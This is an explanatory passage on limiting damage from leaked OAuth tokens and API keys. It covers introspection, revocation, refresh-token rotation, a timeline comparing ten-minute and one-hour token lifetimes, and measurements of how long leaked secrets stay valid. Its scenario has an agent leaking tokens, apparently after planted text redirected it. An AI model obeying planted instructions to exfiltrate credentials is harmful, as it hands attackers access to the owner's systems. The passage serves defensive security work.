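With introspection, the API checks with the authorization server whether the token is still active. Checking on every request makes revocation take effect at once but slows each request, so many APIs reuse a result for a short time. Alternatively, the authorization server can notify APIs when it ends a session, using a standard for shared security signals such as CAEP. This adds no delay to ordinary requests, but both sides have to support it.

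The owner has to revoke the refresh token as well, because the attacker can exchange it for new access tokens. Under OAuth's revocation standard, a server that revokes a refresh token should also revoke the related access tokens if it can. It doesn't have to revoke the refresh token when it revokes an access token, so the refresh token may still work if the owner revokes only the access token. The owner also has to end the login session and revoke any API keys or other credentials that the attacker created during it.

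Lodderstedt and colleagues accept replacing a public client's refresh token after each use as an alternative to binding it. Replacing the token can also expose a theft. If a thief uses a copied refresh token first, the real client will later present the same token. The server can't tell which of them is the thief, but it can cancel the current refresh token and require a new login.

If an agent caused the leak, the owner should stop it and remove the planted text before issuing new tokens.

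### A leak under two token lifetimes

Suppose an agent leaks a new access token and its refresh token at 9:00. Both are bearer tokens, and the API checks access tokens without introspection. The thief can keep renewing until the owner responds:

| Time | Event | With ten-minute access tokens | With one-hour access tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent leaks both tokens | The thief has access | The thief has access |
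| 9:10 | | The first access token expires, and the thief renews it | The first access token still works |
| 9:30 | A scanner alerts the owner | The thief still has access | The thief still has access |
| 9:45 | The owner revokes the refresh token and ends the session | The thief can't renew again | The thief can't renew again |
| Latest end of access | | 9:55 | 10:45 |

The last row assumes that the thief renewed the access token just before 9:45. If detection takes *D*, the response takes *R* and an access token lasts *L*, the thief can have access for up to *D* + *R* + *L*. That is 55 minutes with the shorter tokens and 1 hour 45 minutes with the longer ones. Introspection on every request would cut both to 45 minutes. If the owner had revoked only the access token, the thief could have kept getting new ones until the refresh token expired.

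If the agent had leaked only the access token, a ten-minute token would have expired 20 minutes before the alert. A one-hour token would have worked until 10:00, even after the owner ended the session.

### How long leaked secrets keep working

The working API keys that Demir and colleagues found had been public for an average of 12 months, and some for five years. The average probably overstates how long a typical leaked key lasts, because the researchers could only trace keys that still worked in September 2025, which excludes those that owners had revoked quickly.

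Within 14 days of the researchers telling the owners, the number of keys visible on the websites fell by 50%, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After 172 days, 660 still worked. Many owners had apparently deleted the key from the page and assumed that this was enough, but anyone who had already copied it could keep using it. Owners revoked 55% of the AWS keys within two weeks, but only one key each for Telegram and the link-shortening service Bitly.

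Secrets leaked in public code seem to stay valid even longer, according to GitGuardian, a vendor reporting its own measurements. Of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. A GitGuardian chart shows a share of 77% for secrets from 2025. If the years are comparable, owners revoke about a quarter of leaked secrets fairly soon and very few of the rest in any later year.

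GitGuardian thinks teams delay replacing a key because doing so can break whatever depends on it. It analysed data that malware had stolen from 6,943 developer and build machines, and found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine. Someone who replaces one has to find and update every copy that a program still uses.
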